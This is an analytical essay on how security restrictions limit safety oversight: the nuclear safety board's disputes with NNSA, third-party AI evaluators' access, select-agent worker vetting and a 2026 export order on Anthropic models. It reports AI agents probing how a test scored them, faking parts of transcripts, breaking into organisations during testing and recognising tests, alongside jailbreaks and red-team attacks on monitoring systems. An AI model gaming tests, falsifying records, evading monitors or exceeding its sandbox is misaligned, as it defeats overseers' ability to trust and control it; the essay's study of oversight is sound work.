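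This disagreement stopped a safety review of the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives. The Board's staff were examining the testers because stray electricity entering a weapon could be very dangerous, and they asked for 33 documents. NNSA and its contractors met with the staff in January and February, but on 11 March NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. By July the Board said it had been unable to carry out the review. NNSA did not give secrecy as its reason for the pause, though documents about the testers may well contain secrets.

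Some career officials at the department gave another explanation for its silence, that the Board lacked a quorum. A quorum is three members, and the Board has had fewer since January 2025. Its only remaining member is Patricia Lee, who signed the letters to Wright and Congress. In October 2025, Malone reported in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the Board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January unless the administration filled the vacancies. When Summers left the Board, he delegated some of its powers to senior staff, including requiring reports from the department, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*.

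The Board replies that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The vacancies still show a weakness in the Board's independence. The Board does not answer to the Energy Secretary, but the president chooses its members and can weaken its oversight by leaving seats empty, even if no one refuses it a document.

There is no evidence yet that any of these refusals has caused an accident. The Board has documented reviews it could not do and warnings it could not give in time, while weapons production is increasing. Its letters give one side of the dispute, and the Secretary has not answered. But the record gives little reason to think that security required the refusals. By the Board's account, the department and its contractors gave it access for most of three decades, when the sites held the same kinds of secrets.

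A security argument for restricting access would be easiest to make for the Nevada databases. A remote account that opens several databases is a target for hackers, and a stolen password could reveal far more than a stolen report. If NNSA were worried about this, it could let cleared Board staff read the databases on a computer at the site. When the staff asked in March to have their access restored, NNSA told them the request was under review.

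## Outside evaluators at AI developers

Outsiders can normally test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. The nuclear safety board had a legal right to the information that the Energy Department withheld in 2026, but a third-party evaluator usually has only a contract. Developers limit access partly because of the risk of theft, but also for reasons that have little to do with it.

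### What evaluators ask for

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels of access, taken from earlier research. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model questions, see its answers and receive basic documents. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and detailed records of how the developer built and tested the model.

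Evaluators can show that a model can do something dangerous just by prompting it. If it writes working attack code for a tester, it could do the same for a criminal. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to answer, it may have been trained not to, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer.

Evaluators ask for versions of a model with the filters and refusals removed, to see what someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the weights. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary. With the raw reasoning, an evaluator can sometimes tell whether a model did something harmful by mistake or on purpose.

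Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. An evaluator can use it to find out whether the extra training brings out an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal, or how easily someone could undo the model's safety training.

White-box access also lets evaluators look for the causes of a model's behaviour. They can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and test whether altering them changes what the model does. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that explanations based only on a model's answers may identify the wrong cause. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in a test may not last. Activations might also help evaluators with this problem.

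Evaluators can learn about problems outside the model from documents and staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

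Evaluators can find still more by working inside a company. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported similar results in October, after one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Such flaws are in the company's systems around the model, so questioning the model is a poor way to find them.

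### The RUSI taskforce

The report by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from the AI companies. Taskforce members and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026.

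The report names seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- Model theft means copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation means changing the model so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it.
- A safety bypass means getting round the safeguards without changing the model.
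- Accidental exposure means leaking sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise means stealing an evaluator's passwords or keys.
- Access persistence means that access continues after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

Weaponisation, the taskforce's term for using the model to cause harm, can result from the others but has its own column in the matrix. Each row is a type of access. The report gives the number of types as six in its summary and seven in its main text, but the matrix has eight rows. Most combinations are rated low, medium or high.

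| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Safety bypass |
| Reading its internal workings | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing its internal workings | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Settings, such as its standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
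| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence |
| Computers that run the model | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Theft is a high risk in only one row of the table, so the argument that outside access could lead to theft of the model is strongest against letting evaluators read its internal workings. It is much weaker against giving them more testing time or an interview with an engineer.

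A high rating means that this type of access is one of the main ways to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it, but not that the attack is likely. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. The taskforce acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, calls the ratings indicative, and wants evaluators and developers to revise them as they gain experience. The report describes questions and test results as the least risky kinds of access overall, although only the settings row has no high rating.

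For each risk, the taskforce proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. Some barely hinder evaluators, such as hardware security keys and passwords that expire when a test ends. Others, such as approving access only to what each task needs, could prevent an evaluator from following up on something unexpected.

### What it costs to protect the weights

The rating for stealing a model by reading its internal workings shows how the controls might affect an evaluation. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an evaluator might ask for the weights, so that it can run the model, record the activations and look for a pattern that appears only in tests. An evaluator who can copy the weights could sell them, and a thief who breaks into the evaluator's computers could take them.

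The taskforce suggests technical controls such as secure enclaves and "no-export environments". A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that runs approved code on data nobody outside it can read. In a no-export environment, evaluators can work with the data but cannot take it away. The taskforce also suggests screening the evaluator's staff, recording their sessions, and requiring them to destroy the data afterwards.

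The evaluator could still do most of the experiment, but it would have to use software that runs in the developer's environment, and it might be unable to copy the recordings out because they can be very large. For illustration, if a model computes 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every word, and each number takes up two bytes, recording them all takes two megabytes per word. A transcript of 100,000 words would then fill 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to move under the earlier example of a cap of one megabyte per second.

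Destroying the data creates a clearer conflict between safety and security. If the developer later disputes the finding, the evaluator has no data to check, and another scientist cannot repeat the analysis. But any copy kept as evidence could be stolen. The developer could keep a sealed copy for disputes, although the evaluator would then have to trust the company it had criticised.

Session recordings also show the developer what the evaluator examined, so a careless or dishonest developer could fix only the behaviour that the evaluator tested. Developers could reduce this problem by letting only their security staff read the recordings.

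### Leaks and attacks through outsiders

Outside access has gone wrong at AI developers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including the weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the strongest example because Meta could not take the weights back. In a no-export environment, the researchers could have used the weights without downloading them and would have had no file to share.

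Another of the taskforce's examples is less relevant to evaluators. A contractor that helped Anthropic with fine-tuning, but did not evaluate models, left open to the public a folder that showed which websites its workers should use. Business Insider, which reported the leak, found no evidence that anyone had misused the folder. The taskforce says many of its examples do not come from third-party evaluations.

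In March 2026 a researcher at METR, an outside evaluator, ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using an app mostly written by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent for the key the agent used to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of computing, which the developer had been giving METR for free.

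METR (2026) said it missed the theft partly because its own tests use so much computing that the extra usage did not stand out. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

In May, attackers targeted METR. They tried stolen passwords, sent staff deceptive messages and probed its public websites. METR had been warned that they wanted money and might be looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally put some confidential model outputs in a database that was reachable from a public website because of a flaw. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes that the attackers never found the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

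These are METR's own conclusions, but an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft. METR also deserves credit for publishing its mistakes despite depending on developers' trust. The May incident came close to a real leak even though METR already had rules to prevent one. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published in February, describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to small groups inside METR. Researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

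Outside testers can also contribute to accidents. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Anthropic's models were working in an environment run by Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company, when they broke into three organisations during testing. The models' instructions wrongly said that the environment had no internet connection. Nobody stole a model, but the case shows that moving a test outside the developer does not necessarily make it safer.

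Insiders also pose a risk. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computing centres where the company trains its models. A developer that gives thousands of employees access cannot reasonably treat six carefully vetted evaluators as its main risk. However, an evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target.

Stricter security may also reduce the number of evaluators. The taskforce suggests that developers assess an evaluator's security before giving it access. METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, could hire a security lead. A small university group might fail the same assessment, and developers would then lose its different methods and suspicions.

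### What testers get

In July 2026 some testers complained that they had days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit prevented them from running large tests. Chan thought such problems arose because companies can refuse access. Evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", he said.

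But some evaluators have had much better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's knowledge, but could not have made them hard to shut down. In the report, METR thanks the companies for more access and editorial independence than earlier evaluations had involved.

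The online essay *Model access for third-parties* lists five reasons why outsiders might fall behind a developer's own staff, in expected order of importance: models that companies never release, delays before release, safeguards, cost and usage limits, and the lack of fine-tuning. The essay is mainly about outsiders using models for their own work, but the same obstacles can affect testing. One commenter wrote that Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour, did not then have access to Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research. Another pointed out that METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions.

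Some commenters also discussed whether evaluators should say what access they have. One argued that an evaluator known to have special access becomes a target for hackers, a reasonable worry after METR's experience in May. Others thought it would be clearly bad if evaluators could not complain publicly about a restriction on a model already on sale. An evaluator could avoid most of the security risk by describing its access after the test, when its keys no longer work.

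Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to do more. They must give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. But the code does not define "sufficient", so a developer and an evaluator can both believe they are following it while disagreeing about whether the evaluator should get the model's weights.

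### Testing by governments

Governments can vet their own testers and work in secure buildings, which addresses some of the developers' concerns. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had supplied versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested 30 models in the two years to 2025.

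The American agreements allow testing in classified settings. That should let testers compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, which a private evaluator could not legally use. But an outside scientist could not check such a test, and other developers might never learn the results. Classification may be unavoidable for a question about nuclear weapons, but it is harder to justify if the same test shows that a model lies to its users.

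Government testers may also have a narrower purpose. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. Accidents at American companies can fall within national security, but an agency mainly concerned with foreign rivals may give them less attention.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows how a developer can limit an outside review and how willing it can be to help. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

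OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. They could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded incidents during earlier training, so the investigators could not judge whether it had missed a warning in May. It also excluded its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's own report covered events before and after the attack, but METR did not check its claims.

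Within these limits, the investigators had good access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. The reasoning helped them conclude that the agents had attacked mainly to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal its answers. With only a log of the agents' actions, those two motives would have been hard to tell apart.

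The extra visits also gave the investigators more reliable evidence than they would have had after the planned two days. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of one of the main agents. By then, OpenAI had also given them more complete transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data.

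Time was probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. The agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though always on a small scale.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. The omitted quotations were short and would hardly have helped anyone copy a model, though some might have hinted at how OpenAI trains its models.

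OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future accidents had affected its drafting and editing decisions. METR stood by its findings, but its admission is direct evidence that voluntary access can influence what an evaluator writes.

A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The reader suggested that if companies refused, the law should require it for serious incidents. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

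### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies much as employees do. OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, leading developers signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation but does not say how evaluators should work.

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter from evaluators asking for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter also said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies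 they assess, a condition Faculty does not meet.

The companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not ask to approve whole reports.

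On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without permission, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

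METR also cannot access customer data, privileged material or model architecture inside the company. It can see documents and talk to staff but may not see exactly how a model is built. This employee-level access falls short of white-box access as Hurel and colleagues define it, and an evaluator who wanted to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings might still need more.

Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The security case for checking a text before publication is stronger for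 that subject than for most.

METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. METR has not announced a comparable arrangement at OpenAI, although its three-week test of the company's monitoring systems came out in October. Six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant who said the team would spend most of its time just keeping up.

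### How far security explains the limits

Preventing theft has little to do with why tests are short. A thief with a valid key can do a lot of damage in a day, and the testers who complained in July described companies racing to release new models. Cost also matters, because tests of advanced hacking skills use a great deal of computing, and one evaluator told Axios that a single undisclosed software flaw for use in testing can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

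Usage limits are easier to justify on security grounds. Training an imitation of a model takes a very large number of its answers, and a spending limit might have stopped the person who stole METR's key. But OpenAI gave METR unusually high limits during the Hugging Face investigation, so a developer can raise the limit for a known evaluator and monitor the account. A developer that doesn't is more likely to want the computing power for something else than to be worried about security.

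Some barriers to outside evaluation are legal. At a workshop in October 2024, researchers and company staff called for legal protection for people who test AI models. People who test software security already have such protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). For companies, an outside report could end up in court, as OpenAI's own research already has.

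Trade secrets are harder to separate from security. A company that hides its training methods from a competitor is protecting its profits, but the same methods could help a hostile government build a similar model. The taskforce's category of capability reconstruction covers both. This overlap is a good reason to remove technical details from a published report, but a weaker reason to demand approval of the whole text, which would also let the company cut findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can protect its secrets with a short list of things it may remove.

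There is no evidence that a developer has refused access specifically to hide a bad result. Such evidence would be hard to find, because an evaluator that depends on the company might not challenge its stated reason for refusing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Two precautions that the companies discussed with evaluators in October would create conflicts between safety and security. One is to have an employee watch the evaluators as they work. An observer could notice someone copying a secret, but an engineer might not admit a mistake to evaluators in front of a colleague who could tell the boss. METR had proposed interviewing staff privately. Companies could check what evaluators carry out of the building without listening to their conversations.

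Another security measure is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Someone who knows both companies could carry secrets between them, but could also notice that both have made the same dangerous mistake, which neither company can see alone.

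## Who is allowed to do the work

A company can watch its few outside evaluators, but employees need access every day, often with nobody watching, so security rules try to keep dangerous people from getting it. This screening works against safety if it also keeps out people who would have prevented or noticed an accident. Pathogen researchers have complained for years that it does, but they have offered little evidence. AI developers had faced nothing comparable until June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from two of the company's models.

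### The FBI check

Under the USA PATRIOT Act, a "restricted person" may not possess, ship or receive a select agent. Edwin lists the people this covers:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and any fugitive from justice
- anyone who uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- anyone in the United States illegally
- anyone whom the authorities have ruled mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
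- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- nationals of countries that the State Department has found to support international terrorism.

The nationality rule covers only a handful of countries, and the statute exempts US permanent residents from it. China and Saudi Arabia are not among those countries, so their citizens can work with anthrax in an American laboratory if they pass the rest of the check.

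The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for restricted persons and sends the result to the Federal Select Agent Program, which grants or refuses access. The FBI repeats the check every three years and looks for changes in between. The check does not assess skill, so a clumsy technician with a clean record passes while an expert with an old felony conviction fails.

In 2018, 8,434 people had active approvals, and the programme denied access to 24. If about a third of the approved people came up for renewal that year, the FBI ran at least 2,800 checks, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a denial. The estimate is rough and leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail. By the end of 2024, about 8,900 people had approval.

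The check itself therefore cannot have removed many people from the field. If the security rules drove researchers away, they did so mainly through paperwork, delay and the cost of complying.

Concentrating on people makes sense for security because an inventory can miss a theft of bacteria. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), written by a committee of scientists and security specialists, advised laboratories to stop relying on counts of vials and to control and record who has access to the agents, where and when.

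### Suitability for the most dangerous agents

The FBI check finds only what is already on record. In 2012 the government added a more personal assessment for people working with 15 biological agents it called Tier 1, including those that cause anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. Tier 1 agents pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most potential to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage.

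An institution with Tier 1 agents must decide whether each worker is suitable before giving them access, and must keep reviewing the decision. Staff must also report conditions, in themselves or in colleagues, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or protect the agents. This part of the rule serves safety directly, because a technician who comes to work drunk or exhausted is dangerous in a high-containment laboratory even if they mean no harm.

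The same rule that protects the agents from unstable workers could make some workers more dangerous by discouraging them from asking for help when they are ill. A technician taking medication for depression may fear losing access if they report it. They may say nothing, or avoid treatment, and their supervisor will not know to give them lighter duties. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

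In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national scheme for assessing workers' reliability. It found little evidence that such schemes identify insiders who would do harm, and worried about the effect on research. The 2012 rules are looser than the scheme it rejected because each institution designs its own assessment, but this leaves institutions unsure what to do. Several people asked the National Science and Technology Council's committee for better guidance, and some said the requirements made it harder to recruit highly qualified scientists.

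### Did researchers leave?

The National Research Council's committee took seriously the possibility that researchers were leaving the field, but it had few figures. It cited a survey of lead researchers at federally funded biodefence centres, in which more than 90% thought the government should regulate select agents but most were worried about whether they were complying. The survey covered people who had stayed in the field, so it cannot show how many had left.

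The committee also asked what would happen to long-standing research if the government added the organism being studied to the list and the lead researcher then failed the FBI check. It recommended keeping the check but widening the appeal, so that people could explain the circumstances of an old offense as well as correct factual errors. It wanted the government programme to regularly evaluate its security benefits and its intended and unintended effects on research.

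Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues (2010) tried to measure those effects in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

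The field grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and newcomers each year and more collaboration between institutions. But authors came and went faster than they did in *Klebsiella* research, and each million dollars of funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before.

These results are hard to interpret because the government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters. The money could have attracted researchers faster than the rules drove them away, in which case the field would have grown more without the rules. The extra money could also explain some of the bad results, because new laboratories cost a lot before they produce any papers, and people who follow a grant into a subject may leave when it ends. The comparison with *Klebsiella* corrects for general trends in publishing, but not for the increase in spending.

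The faster turnover is the finding most relevant to safety, because authors who leave take their experience with them. But authorship is an imperfect measure of who is at risk, because a technician who handles the bacteria every day may never be named on a paper.

In 2015, the National Science and Technology Council's committee received reports of departures but no data on them. Some people also told the committee that researchers might move to countries with looser rules, which would shift the risk of accidents abroad rather than reduce it.

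More recent figures do not suggest that people are still leaving in large numbers. Between 2018 and 2024 the number of approved people rose by about 5% while the number of registered institutions fell, so the average number of approved people per institution rose from 33 to about 39. However, the totals include support staff and do not distinguish experienced scientists from new technicians.

Roughly 200 institutions disposed of their stocks rather than register, and the committee heard that inventory rules had also led to the destruction of potentially valuable material. Destroying a stock prevents accidents with it, but a laboratory that tests food or patients' samples may need a known strain to confirm that its test works. Some food companies stopped working with Tier 1 agents because of the cost, and the committee heard that this could slow the response to contaminated food.

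### How a smaller workforce could affect safety

People learn to work in high containment largely by working beside experienced staff. If experienced staff leave faster, those who remain each have more beginners to supervise. If too few people have approval, the same ones must cover nights and weekends, and fatigue makes mistakes more likely. A shortage also leaves fewer specialists to review risky experiments, although a reviewer can read a proposal without access to the biological agent.

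When workers leave, the number of accidents depends partly on whether others take over their work. Suppose 1,000 workers each carry out 100 risky procedures a year, and one procedure in 10,000 exposes somebody, which makes ten exposures a year. If 300 workers leave and their work stops, the total falls to seven. If the remaining workers take over the work and become tired enough to expose somebody once in 8,000 procedures, the total rises to 12.5.

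There is no good evidence that screening has caused an accident in this way. Army inspectors found undertrained junior staff supervising safety at Fort Detrick, but those staff were there before the 2002 law took effect. The later rise in reported releases is not good evidence either, because it may reflect better reporting.

The evidence on diagnosis is only slightly stronger. Public health laboratories told the committee that a shortage of approved staff could delay tests on patients' samples. Late diagnosis seriously harmed a researcher at Texas A&M, but most of the delay came before anyone suspected *Brucella*, so more approved staff in the testing laboratory would have helped little.

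The Texas A&M case is better evidence for limiting who does the work. If the university had enforced its access rules, the unauthorised researcher would have stayed out of the aerosol chamber or gone through the approval process first, which might have exposed the lack of training.

The committee proposed ways to reduce delays without letting in anyone the FBI had not checked. It said a person approved at one institution should be able to move to another without waiting for a new check, as long as both institutions report any problems, and that officials should be able to speed up approvals in an emergency. The health and agriculture secretaries can already exempt people temporarily while they respond to an outbreak.

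### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations, mainly to defend computer systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 9 June the head of testing at Britain's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, a general method for getting round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had also found a way to make Fable look for software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

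On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

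Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company had no way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them that evening. It also argued that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find.

An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had said it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its national security systems. An export control letter can take effect in an afternoon, and Anthropic could apply for licences for particular people. That is a reasonable case for an emergency measure,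 but it does not explain why the letter had to cover Anthropic's staff.

The jailbreak was dangerous because outsiders could use it to bypass Fable's safeguards. Barring Anthropic's foreign engineers did nothing to prevent that, and may have kept away some of the people who could repair the safeguards. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals.

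About two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the government withdrew the controls altogether. The withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports, so foreign staff could use the models again.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method in most cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government more early access to its models and more information about jailbreaks. Neither the filter nor the promises depended on the nationality of Anthropic's staff.

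### What the order did to safety work

There appears to be no public account of how the 18 days affected Anthropic's safety research. Its foreign staff could still use older models, and a short interruption may have done little lasting harm. The warnings at the time were predictions. For example, a commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* said a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams" and push people towards less open ways of working.

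The order could still have damaged outside review. Anthropic said Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the institute had announced its partial jailbreak of the model three days before the order. The order kept the model from foreign spies, but it also covered foreign governments, so the institute would have needed a licence to check whether a repair worked.

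The institute was later refused early access to another model without any such order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before the September release, although similar American organisations had access. Worry about new controls might have influenced that decision, but so might commercial or practical considerations.

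Nationality rules could also restrict safety staff heavily because of what they test. An article from the law and policy site Just Security, reprinted in part in Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, points out that a model's answers can themselves be export-controlled information. For example, someone testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon may receive such information if it can, while a foreign engineer who makes the model run faster might never see any. To avoid breaking the law, a company could therefore take its foreign staff off dangerous-capability tests first, even if they were its best testers.

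The order also makes safety research harder to plan. The government withdrew it only for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and could issue a similar one for the next model. A manager planning a year of work cannot know whether half the team will suddenly lose access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

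### Three insiders

Spies and thieves with legitimate access do exist. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, someone the government had trusted to protect the country against anthrax carried out the worst known attack with a select agent in the United States.

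In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets about its AI computing centres. Mint reports that he took thousands of pages to benefit China. In early October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. He has not been convicted, and OpenAI has dismissed him.

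The table gives a rough judgement of which rules would have excluded each man, taking the FBI's conclusion and the OpenAI allegations as true.

| Rule | Anthrax letters | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on everyone who is not a US citizen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Export rules, which exempt permanent residents | No | Yes, unless he was a permanent resident | No |
| Select agent list of restricted persons | No | Probably not | Probably not |
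| Continuing assessment by the employer | Possibly | Possibly | Unknown |

Ivins was born in Ohio, so no rule about nationality would have affected him. The FBI check began after the letters, and he kept working with anthrax for several years while it was in force. A continuing assessment might have done better. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. But the panel already knew whom the FBI suspected, and warning signs are much easier to see in a suspect's file than in one file among thousands.

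Prosecutors described the Google engineer as a Chinese national. A check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because prosecutors say he began copying files in 2022. According to the indictment, he pasted the information into a notes application on his work laptop and uploaded it from there, and a colleague scanned his badge so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. Better monitoring of computers and doors might have caught him without excluding anyone.

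The OpenAI case shows a gap in export controls. Anthropic described the June order as covering "any foreign national", but export regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, a less reliable source, also reported that permanent residents were exempt. If so, the same order at OpenAI would have excluded many employees but not the man now accused of spying on the company.

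### Nationality or individual vetting

The best argument for nationality rules is that a foreign government can pressure its own citizens. It can threaten an engineer's parents at home or refuse to renew a passport, and an honest person with no criminal record may give in. No database check would find this risk. Checking nationality is also quicker than judging character.

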